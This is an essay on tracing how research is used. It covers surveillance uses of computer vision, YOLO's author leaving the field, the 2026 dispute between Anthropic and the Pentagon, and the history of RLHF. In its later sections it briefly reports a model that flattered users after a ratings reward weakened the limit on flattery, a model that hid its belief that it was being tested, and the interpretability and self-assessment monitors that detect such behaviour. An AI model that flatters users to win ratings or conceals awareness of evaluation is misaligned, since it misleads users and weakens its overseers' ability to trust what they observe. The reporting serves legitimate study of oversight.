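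Secrecy also kept inventions off the market, which patent citations alone cannot show. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had not reviewed were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were there in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

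Some owners also changed what they worked on. Owners were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in a field between 1946 and 1950 if officials had hidden all of their wartime applications in that field than if officials had hidden almost none. This estimate again excludes government contractors. It is unclear how much of the drop came from owners cutting their research and how much came from owners just not patenting it.

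Gross's main concern about the citation results is that officials may have changed their standards during the war. If they hid only the very best inventions in 1945, those patents would have attracted more citations anyway. But officials hid about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945, which suggests that their standards loosened, if anything. Looser standards would make the harm from secrecy look smaller than it was. Patents also did not have to list their references until 1947, so the data omit many of the earliest follow-on inventions.

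The effect also disappears when contractors are included in the sample, which is another reason for caution. Among contractors alone, longer secrecy made no detectable difference. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted people, especially military suppliers, which may have been enough to keep the work going. If so, restricting research to a trusted circle slows that circle much less than it slows everyone else.

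Even for the other owners, the estimate does not isolate the effect of hiding information, because a secrecy order also kept owners from patenting an invention or selling it openly. Some follow-on work may have been lost because it was no longer profitable.

### Would the results hold for computer vision?

The NIH result comes from a field where paywalls mattered more than usual. Staudt notes that life scientists seldom circulate papers before publication. Computer vision researchers routinely post free preprints, and CVPR papers are free online, so a similar rule would change very little. The NIH estimates are only a rough guide to what would happen if computer vision became less open, which is the more relevant question. Putting a vision paper behind a journal paywall would not restrict access much while a preprint and the code were still online.

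Company readers might also respond differently from those in the medical study. Large camera makers can afford journals, and firms such as Microsoft write many of the vision papers that patents cite. Probst and colleagues' result for small firms suggests that closing the research would hinder these large firms less than a start-up like Clearview, whose founder learned from published papers and open-source tools. But Staudt found that most of the extra academic citations to newly free papers came from universities and rich countries, where readers often have subscriptions, so free papers may get more use partly because they are easier to find.

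Computer vision also moves faster. Patents cite its papers several years sooner than they cite science as a whole, and code spreads faster still. A secrecy order that delayed a radar patent by two and a half years had a measurable effect on later inventions. The same delay in computer vision could set other researchers back several rounds of conference papers, or hardly at all if another group published the same method within months.

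The wartime policy would be hard to apply to vision research because inventors might already have presented their method at a conference by the time an official read the patent application. Secrecy orders are also rare today, with 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

### Paywalls, withheld code and work never done

Debates about publishing often treat several kinds of restraint as one choice, but they leave other people with very different things:

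| What the researcher does | What others can still obtain | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the paper behind a paywall | the full method, for a fee or from a free copy | patents cited papers 12% to 42% more under free-access rules |
| Publishes the paper but withholds the code or weights | the idea and the reported results | neither policy tested this |
| Does not do the work | nothing, until somebody else does it | neither policy tested this |

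The wartime orders do not fit any of these rows. They kept existing inventions secret, which is much more restrictive than a paywall. But this is different from never doing the work, because the inventors still knew how to make what they had invented.

Withholding code mainly affects people who could not write it themselves. A company such as Hikvision can rebuild a re-identification method from a good paper and train it on its own footage, but a small police contractor may need a finished model. If the weights are also withheld, users have to train the model themselves, which requires computing power and a large set of pictures. The old face datasets are still available, so this would be only a modest obstacle for face recognition.

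Not doing the research could have the largest effect or none, depending on how soon another group would produce the same result. The NIH study estimated the effect of paywalls on existing papers, so its range of 12% to 27% can't be used to predict how much abandoning a project would reduce surveillance patents.

### Who gains more from publication

Even if publication increases use, some of that use may protect people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) compares how much published research helps people who would misuse a technology with how much it helps people who would prevent misuse. The benefit to each side depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether an adequate protection exists and whether they can put it in place.

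The balance therefore varies by field. Publishing software flaws often favours defenders because the maker of a web browser, for example, can usually fix a flaw and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same about AI research. The form of publication also matters, because skilled teams can use a new idea, while less skilled ones gain more from code or trained weights.

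Shevlane and Dafoe mention face recognition as a worry but do not test their argument on it. Face recognition is hard to defend against because people cannot update their faces as they can software. Open research has still helped defenders in several ways.

Bias audits are the clearest success. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A repeat test later that year found that all three companies had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women.

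One of the three companies was Megvii, whose face recognition software had also passed Huawei's test of a "Uyghur alert". An audit that leads to more accurate software can protect people from mistakes, such as an arrest based on a false match. But greater accuracy does not help someone whom a government has correctly identified and wants to find, and it may make that person's situation worse.

Spoofing research protects face logins from fraud, but it can also expose activists who hide their identity. Computer security researchers treat anyone who fools the camera as an attacker, though a protester who does so may need protection.

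Defensive tools have a further disadvantage against cameras and photo collections. Fawkes, a free program that University of Chicago researchers released in 2020, makes small changes to photographs so that face recognition programs trained on them learn the wrong features. Other researchers soon showed that newer programs could overcome the changes. A company can wait for a better program because the people in the photographs cannot alter the copies it has already collected.

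Published research is also useful as evidence. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court, in *State v. Arteaga*, ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face search that had helped identify him, including the program's error rates. Public accuracy tests help lawyers know which figures to ask for and how to interpret them. Because the Dalian paper was public, critics could question how the researchers had obtained the students' photographs, and Curtin University could investigate. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace found military users of the Duke images through papers those users had published.

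Most of the benefits to defenders come from publishing test results, dataset descriptions and the names of users. Releasing the weights of a program that follows people between cameras mainly helps whoever owns the cameras. The balance is less clear for general papers, which help independent critics understand the technology but also help companies build it. A company can put a new method into its cameras much faster than a court or parliament can restrict it.

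Auditors do not always need full publication. NIST can test face recognition programs that companies keep secret, as it eventually did with Clearview's. A research group could give its model weights to outside testers under an agreement and publish only the results. That would preserve much of the benefit of an audit, but the group would control who could test its work. Buolamwini and Gebru were able to test commercial programs without an invitation because anyone could pay to use them.

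## How much leverage researchers have: the author of YOLO leaves the field

Researchers who give up a line of work prevent later uses of it only if nobody else soon produces the same result. Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision is the field's best-known test of this. He was the first author of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that draws labelled boxes around objects in a picture, such as people, cars and dogs. Earlier detectors proposed regions of the image and then classified each one. YOLO does both in a single pass, so it is fast enough for live video from a car, a factory robot or a security camera.

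### What Redmon said

On 20 February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of the effects he saw his work having. He had loved the work, but the military uses and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore" (quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

The remark came during an argument about the impact statements that NeurIPS had just announced. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that somebody should not submit because of its broader impact. Redmon offered his own career. Grosse thought that predicting the effects of AI takes expertise, and that specialists should do it instead of a paper's authors. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" to say that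 researchers may ignore the effects of their work because the question is hard and other people can answer it.

He had already voiced his doubts in the 2018 paper on YOLO's third version, where he joked that the technology was in good hands at Google and Facebook, and that the military, another big funder of vision research, had never done anything horrible. He wrote that researchers have a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and to reduce it. He disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Office of Naval Research funded his own research.

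Redmon also said that face recognition has more downside than upside, and that it would not be developed if enough researchers thought about the risks. The second claim is about what many researchers could do together, so it might be true even if his own departure changed nothing.

### The versions that followed

In April 2020, two months after the tweet, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released YOLOv4. Bochkovskiy already maintained a popular copy of Redmon's code. By June, the newsletter Import AI (2020) was describing the software's history as one of "multiple owners" and "brand name wars".

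The numbering has since become hard to follow because several groups use the name. It had reached YOLOv13 when the company Ultralytics released YOLO26 on 14 January 2026, according to *YOLO26* (2026). *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota, 2025), a review revised in September 2026, already covers YOLO27 and discusses uses in robotics, agriculture, surveillance and manufacturing.

Two months is too short an estimate of how long it took to replace Redmon. He had stopped some time before he announced it, and the new team had presumably begun before April. The dates of the papers give a better idea:

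| Version | Paper first online | Months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO | June 2015 | |
| YOLOv2 (YOLO9000) | December 2016 | 18 |
| YOLOv3 | April 2018 | 16 |
| YOLOv4 (without Redmon) | April 2020 | 24 |

At the earlier pace, a fourth version would have appeared between August and October 2019, so YOLOv4 was six to eight months late. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two earlier gaps, and Redmon might not have written a fourth version even if he had stayed. Other groups were releasing fast detectors, so a camera maker in 2019 did not have to wait for YOLOv4. The delay to surveillance products was probably shorter than the delay to YOLO, and may have been zero.

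Redmon's departure also had no effect on the first three versions, because their code was already public and anyone could improve it without his help. His choice to release YOLO in 2015 probably mattered more than his choice to stop, although by 2020 he knew much more about how people were using it.

### Contribution and leverage

Leverage is how much a researcher's choice changes what others later build, compared with what would have happened anyway:

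- Leverage = use of the technology if the researcher does the work − use if the researcher does not

A researcher can produce an important result and still have little leverage. If a rival group would have published a detector as good as YOLO three months later, Redmon could have delayed the technology only three months by withholding his work, however many products contained his code. Patent citations are therefore of limited help to a researcher deciding whether to quit.

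The second term in the formula depends mainly on replaceability, the likelihood that someone else would soon produce the same result. Nobody can observe replaceability directly for a particular paper, but a simple model shows how it behaves.

Suppose that 20 laboratories could each produce a certain result, such as a reliable way to follow a person between cameras. Each has a 20% chance of succeeding within a year, independently of the others. A laboratory fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each laboratory still working on the problem:

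- Chance that nobody succeeds = 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of laboratories still working

| Laboratories that abstain | Still working | Chance that nobody succeeds within a year | Average wait for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.2% | 1.0 year |
| 1 | 19 | 1.4% | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 10 | 11% | 1.1 years |
| 18 | 2 | 64% | 2.8 years |
| 19 | 1 | 80% | 5.0 years |

(The last column assumes that the remaining laboratories try again every year with the same chance of success, and counts in whole years.)

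In this model, a laboratory's refusal matters most when nearly all the others have already refused. The first laboratory to abstain raises the chance of a year without the result by about 0.3 percentage points, and even if half of them abstain, somebody will probably succeed. Once 18 have stopped, the next one to stop adds 16 points, about 55 times as much as the first.

### What the model assumes

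The 20% and the 20 laboratories are invented, and the results depend even more on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the laboratories succeed or fail independently. Real laboratories read the same papers and wait for the same computer chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the field is ready for the result. If it is ready, each laboratory has a 40% chance of success, and if not, none can succeed. Each still has a 20% chance overall. With all 20 at work, the chance that nobody succeeds is now 50%, almost entirely because the field may not be ready. If ten abstain, it rises only to 50.3%. Abstaining therefore achieves even less than in the original model, because when the result is within reach of one laboratory, the others can reach it too.

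The laboratories in the model are also identical, but in practice one might have the only suitable data or equipment. If one laboratory had a 90% chance of success and the other 19 had 1% each, the chance that nobody would succeed would be 8% with that laboratory and 83% without it. A researcher at that laboratory would have a great deal of leverage. Redmon was hardly in this position by 2020, since anyone could download his code and the standard training images.

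Thirdly, the model leaves out any effect a refusal has on the other laboratories. They might see an opening and work harder, or follow the example. A well-known researcher who explains a refusal in public could persuade others to refuse, and this indirect effect could easily exceed the 0.3 points. We don't know how many people Redmon persuaded.

Delay matters even when other researchers are certain to replace those who abstain. If 18 laboratories abstain in the original model, the other two will still succeed eventually, but the average wait rises by about 1.8 years. A police force that would have run 10,000 searches a year with the resulting technology would run about 18,000 fewer. Legislators would also have more time to decide whether to allow such searches. The wartime secrecy orders are evidence that a temporary restriction can have real effects, though a delay of a few weeks would achieve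 very little.

### Discoveries made twice

Two teams have often made the same discovery at about the same time. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, found a systematic way to collect such cases. When two papers report the same finding, later authors tend to credit both by citing them side by side in the same parenthesis. Searching for pairs of papers that authors repeatedly cite this way yields a list of simultaneous discoveries.

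Each discovery on such a list was replaceable almost at once, because if either team had stopped, the other would still have made it. We can't tell from the list how common this is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one team made. Some of those were probably replaceable too, since a group that learns it has lost a race may abandon the project without publishing.

Bikard has mainly used these pairs to compare what happens to the same idea when different teams have it. In *Made in Academia* (2018), he looked at discoveries made by both a university team and a company team. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents than the company's paper on the same discovery. Bikard argues that inventors pay less attention to academic work because they expect it to be less useful to them.

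This is discouraging for a university researcher thinking of abandoning a surveillance topic, because inventors may take up the result more readily if a company publishes it instead. But the study compared university and company papers that both existed, so it didn't test what inventors do when the university paper is missing. It also wasn't specifically about computer vision.

The same approach would work for vision research. Preprints have exact dates, so one could take 100 well-known detection or re-identification methods, find the earliest independent paper with an equivalent of each, and measure the time between the two. If the typical gap were three months, most individual refusals would achieve little, but if half the methods had no equivalent within three years, researchers would have much more leverage than the YOLO case suggests.

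### Two readings of a widespread practice

Kalluri and colleagues found links to surveillance patents across most of the institutions, nations and subfields they examined. A researcher could see this as a reason not to bother refusing. If hundreds of institutions supply the research that these patents cite, few people will notice the loss of one person or even one university.

One can also read it as a reason for collective rules. If no single laboratory is responsible, closing or shaming one will not help, and only a change in what the whole field accepts could. Kalluri and colleagues similarly argue that moving away from surveillance requires "a reckoning and challenging of the foundations of the discipline", not a small shift in applications.

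The two readings rest on the same facts and correspond to the top and bottom of the table. They differ on whether the field could ever get near the bottom. In the model, a norm that half the laboratories followed would have little effect, and near-universal agreement is hard to imagine when researchers in China, the United States and India all publish many papers on surveillance tasks. A conference rule has some advantage because it binds everyone who submits a paper, including people who would never have refused on their own, though authors who dislike the rule can still publish elsewhere.

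Both readings also treat widespread contributions as replaceable, but the patent study did not examine how many other people could have made each one. A re-identification patent could cite five papers from five universities, each with a technique that nobody else had.

### Birhane's advice and the objections to it

In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane, the patent study's senior author, said individual researchers could "exercise the right to conscientious objection", protest collectively, cancel surveillance projects, or change their focus. She suggested they might study the field's ethics, educate the public, or campaign for better policies.

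Conscientious objection removes one worker from a project, so its direct effect is limited if someone else can take over. Collective protest is meant to get many people to act at once, which is when refusals have power in the model. Changing topics can have an effect even if someone else takes over the old project, because the researcher now produces something different, such as an audit of a police system that nobody else would have done.

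Kevin Zakka, then a Stanford student, objected that Redmon could have stayed in the field and used his reputation to raise awareness. This is a fair point about influence, though Redmon's departure also drew attention to the problem. If only researchers with scruples leave, people who care less about misuse will review the papers and train the students. How serious this is depends on whether those who stay use their influence, since a researcher who stays for that reason but never objects to anything only adds to the research.

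Others suggested that Redmon could work only on medical imaging. He would then not be building a surveillance product, but general methods transfer easily to other uses. A better way to find small tumours in a scan might also find small faces in a crowd. To avoid every such use, a researcher would have to leave computer vision, as Redmon did, or work on problems so specialised that the methods don't transfer.

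Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance so broadly that a researcher who objected to all of it would give up useful safety work, such as pedestrian detection for cars, as well as police systems. Birhane's advice is easier to follow when applied to a narrower set of projects, such as those meant to identify people without their knowledge.

Refusing is also riskier for some researchers than for others. A tenured professor can usually choose another topic. A doctoral student whose supervisor has a grant for person re-identification may lose funding, and a company engineer may lose a job. Collective protest reduces the risk to each person. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers.

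Some people would refuse even if they knew it would make no difference. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist, is offered a job in chemical weapons research, and if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Judged by results alone, George should accept, but Williams thought it also mattered that George would be acting against the commitments he lives by. Redmon gave both kinds of reason. He hoped that enough researchers could stop face recognition, and he also could not ignore what his own work was doing, which was a reason to quit however soon YOLOv4 appeared.

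### A supplier that can say no

The owner of a finished system seems to have much more leverage than a paper's author. Redmon could not take back his published code, but a company that keeps its model private can decide who may use it and on what terms. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested how much control this gives a supplier.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company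 three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

"Surveillance" had a much narrower meaning here than in the patent study. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected only to mass domestic surveillance and supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government may buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. An "all lawful uses" clause would permit this as long as it remained legal.

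The government's supporters reply that elected officials should make such decisions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. It objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is serious because voters can't remove a company's executives, but it is less convincing as a reason to punish a supplier that states its terms in advance and offers to leave. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

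Anthropic did not accept the terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

### How long replacement took

At first Anthropic looked hard to replace. Claude was then the only one of the Pentagon's main AI models used in its classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later described his shock at realising how much the Pentagon relied on it (Ma, 2026). Staff and contractors say in ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* that they were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives.

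Other suppliers still stepped in quickly. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). But in mid-March a Pentagon official expected it to take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude in operations in Iran (interview in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks "for lawful operational use". One was Google, eight years after the Maven protest. The announced wording has no exception for surveillance, though individual contracts might.

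Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest that month. Replacing Anthropic therefore took about seven months, similar to the largest plausible delay in the YOLO case, even though Anthropic controlled a private system and Redmon's code was public.

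The seven months cover the loss of Claude for every purpose, so they don't measure a delay to mass surveillance. The public doesn't know whether the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance, or whether it now uses another company's model for that. Anthropic's control was also weaker than it appeared. The California court found that the company's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

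Using this leverage also reduced it, because the next company to refuse will be easier to replace and less able to withdraw its product. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had learned it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and it now has several commercial suppliers as well as open-source models. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on.

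The result might have been different if the suppliers had acted together. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, use a weaker model, or try to compel a company to cooperate. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers signed with the Pentagon.

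### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its actions were also inconsistent, since Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. Lin struck down one designation, the government-wide ban, and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

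On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and saw no retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and that its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

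Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If Anthropic won, the Pentagon would still not have to use Claude or accept limits on surveillance. Lin noted that the department is free to choose its suppliers, which nobody disputes. The courts are deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses, beyond taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the government can impose such a penalty, fewer companies will join the next refusal, and the Pentagon has already shown that it can replace a single company that refuses.

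## Could the uses of alignment research be traced? The case of learning from human feedback

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Most alignment researchers hope to make AI safer, but they have no more control over how other people use their published methods than Joseph Redmon had over the use of his. Critics often complain that the field has mainly helped companies sell better chatbots. Researchers could test this claim by tracing how alignment papers were later used, as Kalluri and colleagues did for computer vision papers.

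Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, would suit a pilot study. Several of its inventors worried about misaligned AI, and within six years the method was part of ChatGPT, which was then the fastest-growing consumer app on record.

### Learning from pairs of clips

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that gives the reward, which is easy for a video game with points and hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with one learned from people:

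1. The program acts, and the software saves clips of its behaviour that last a second or two.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The first program trains on those scores and produces new clips for people to compare.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a formula that resembles the rating system in chess:

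- Chance that a person prefers clip A = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ), where A and B are the clips' scores

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices.

The judges were contractors who needed no expertise and took three to five seconds per comparison. With about an hour of work, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good formula.

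The paper's introduction gives two motives. It links badly specified rewards to concerns about misalignment, and it says that solving the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Labeling the paper as only safety research or only capability research would leave out one of these motives.

### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but didn't finish its first full project of that kind until 2019. In the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs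 than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful.

OpenAI had made these models the default for its paying customers that January, before the paper came out. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI described it as a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation (DPO), a cheaper way to learn from the same kind of comparisons. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, because it calculates each answer's score from the language model itself:

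- Score of an answer = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. DPO puts these scores into the formula from 2017 and adjusts the model until it predicts people's choices.

Citations connect all these papers, but they aren't enough to determine what counts as a use of the first one. For example, a company that trains with DPO uses human preferences but no reinforcement learning. The term "RLHF" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it only when a reward model is involved, while others use it for any training on human ratings, so a count of "models trained with RLHF" could vary greatly depending on the definition.

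### Four kinds of use

Developers' own reports from 2025 document several purposes for training of this kind.

One is to reduce harm. In August 2025 OpenAI described the "safe completions" it had trained GPT-5 to give. It had trained earlier models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. The new training rewards helpfulness only as far as the answer stays within the company's safety policy. OpenAI reported fewer unsafe answers and more helpful ones, so this example also belongs to the next group.

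Companies use feedback to make products more pleasant and useful, which sometimes makes them less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Companies rarely document so precisely how a feedback signal changed a product.

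The evidence that human feedback raises capability is weaker. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, but the reward came from a program that checked the final answers, not from people. DeepSeek used human preferences later, to make the finished model, R1, more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek's algorithm was a variant of the one in the InstructGPT paper, but that algorithm came from general research on reinforcement learning. Crediting the 2017 paper with the mathematics score would therefore be hard to justify.

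Developers also train models to follow a government's or company's rules about content. Chinese regulations require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's report on R1 says the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of factual questions in Chinese because it had learned to refuse some of them during safety training. Without that training, it would have scored over 70% instead of about 64%. The report does not say which questions it refused. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. This is consistent with the models having been trained to follow political rules, but the bias could also come from the text they originally learned from.

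The United States has rules about content too. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A company could use RLHF to comply, though the order does not require that method.

Some developers use the same methods to remove safeguards from open models.

### Christiano's assessment and the replies

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers have to build basic alignment methods before they can study where those methods fail. He conceded that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable but thought the effect was small, calling it "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that companies could get nearly the same result by training on examples of good answers, and that they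 would have developed RLHF themselves once it became profitable.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's success had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called that unreasonable, but found it acceptable after Habryka explained that he was counting a worldwide total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the delay would be closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because the extra money would go to the companies pursuing such AI most directly.

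Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, for which RLHF can be only partly responsible. Christiano and Habryka mainly disagreed about how large that part was. Christiano pointed to the convenient chat window, the free access, and two years of progress that the public had not noticed. Habryka answered that examples of good answers are harder to collect than human feedback and give developers less control, particularly over the controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

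The discussion turned up two pieces of evidence, neither of them clean:

- OpenAI had released two similar models shortly before ChatGPT. It trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second model was better by a real but modest amount. Other commenters noted that the two may also have differed in their original training data.
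- In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens when a company uses the next best method. He was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and others thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly.

Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing AI's capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is correct but incomplete, because timing affects the harms too. If early RLHF gave safety researchers extra years to study it, companies also had those years to sell it. The argument therefore depends on how much later RLHF would have arrived without the alignment researchers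 and how good the substitutes were, and a study could measure both.

### Interpretability research in a working monitor

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model. Anthropic has documented a use of it that is easier to classify than most uses of RLHF. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into sentences. One language model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close.

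This training does not ensure that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but wants them because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

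*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second monitor at Anthropic, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after it responds. The company has used it since June 2026. As sources for the system, the report names four earlier works on models that monitor themselves, one of them a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

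These records show that the methods are in use and for what purpose, but not how much harm they prevent. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, a figure that measures agreement between two programs. They also say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, but they give no number.

Anthropic's researchers were also writing about their own company's products. It would be harder to find out whether Anthropic used a method from a university group that it did not name.

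### Why patents would miss most of this

Patent offices published over 56,000 patent families (sets of filings for one invention) on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. The figures come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and are summarised by the law firm Loeb & Loeb in *An explosion of GenAI patent filings* (2026).

The method used for computer vision relies on US patents, so it would miss most generative AI patents. According to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 were international, and Chinese applicants, who account for the majority of all families, mostly file in China.

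Patents also appear long after the research they cite. An application can stay unpublished for 18 months, and patents that cite language processing papers do so 13 years after the paper, on average. At that pace, a typical patent citing the 2017 paper would appear around 2030.

Patents are poorly suited to protecting training methods. A rival's chatbot does not reveal how it was trained, so a patent owner would struggle to prove that the rival had copied the method. Secrecy is often better protection. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had used RLHF but declined to give further details of the training method.

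The closest existing patent count covers neighbouring subjects such as fairness and privacy. Septiandri and colleagues traced 1,747 papers on these subjects and found that US patents cite 97 of them (5.6%), while 860 (49%) have a code repository. The share of papers cited by patents ranges from 2.8% for accountability to 7.8% for sustainability.

The 49% figure is probably too high for such research in general, because nearly a quarter of the papers in the original collection were included only because they had public code. The reported average of more than eight years to reach a patent is also less precise than it sounds, because the papers date from 2015 onwards and the patents end in 2022, which gave the team at most about eight years of data. The great majority of the papers had no patent citations by then and may never get any.

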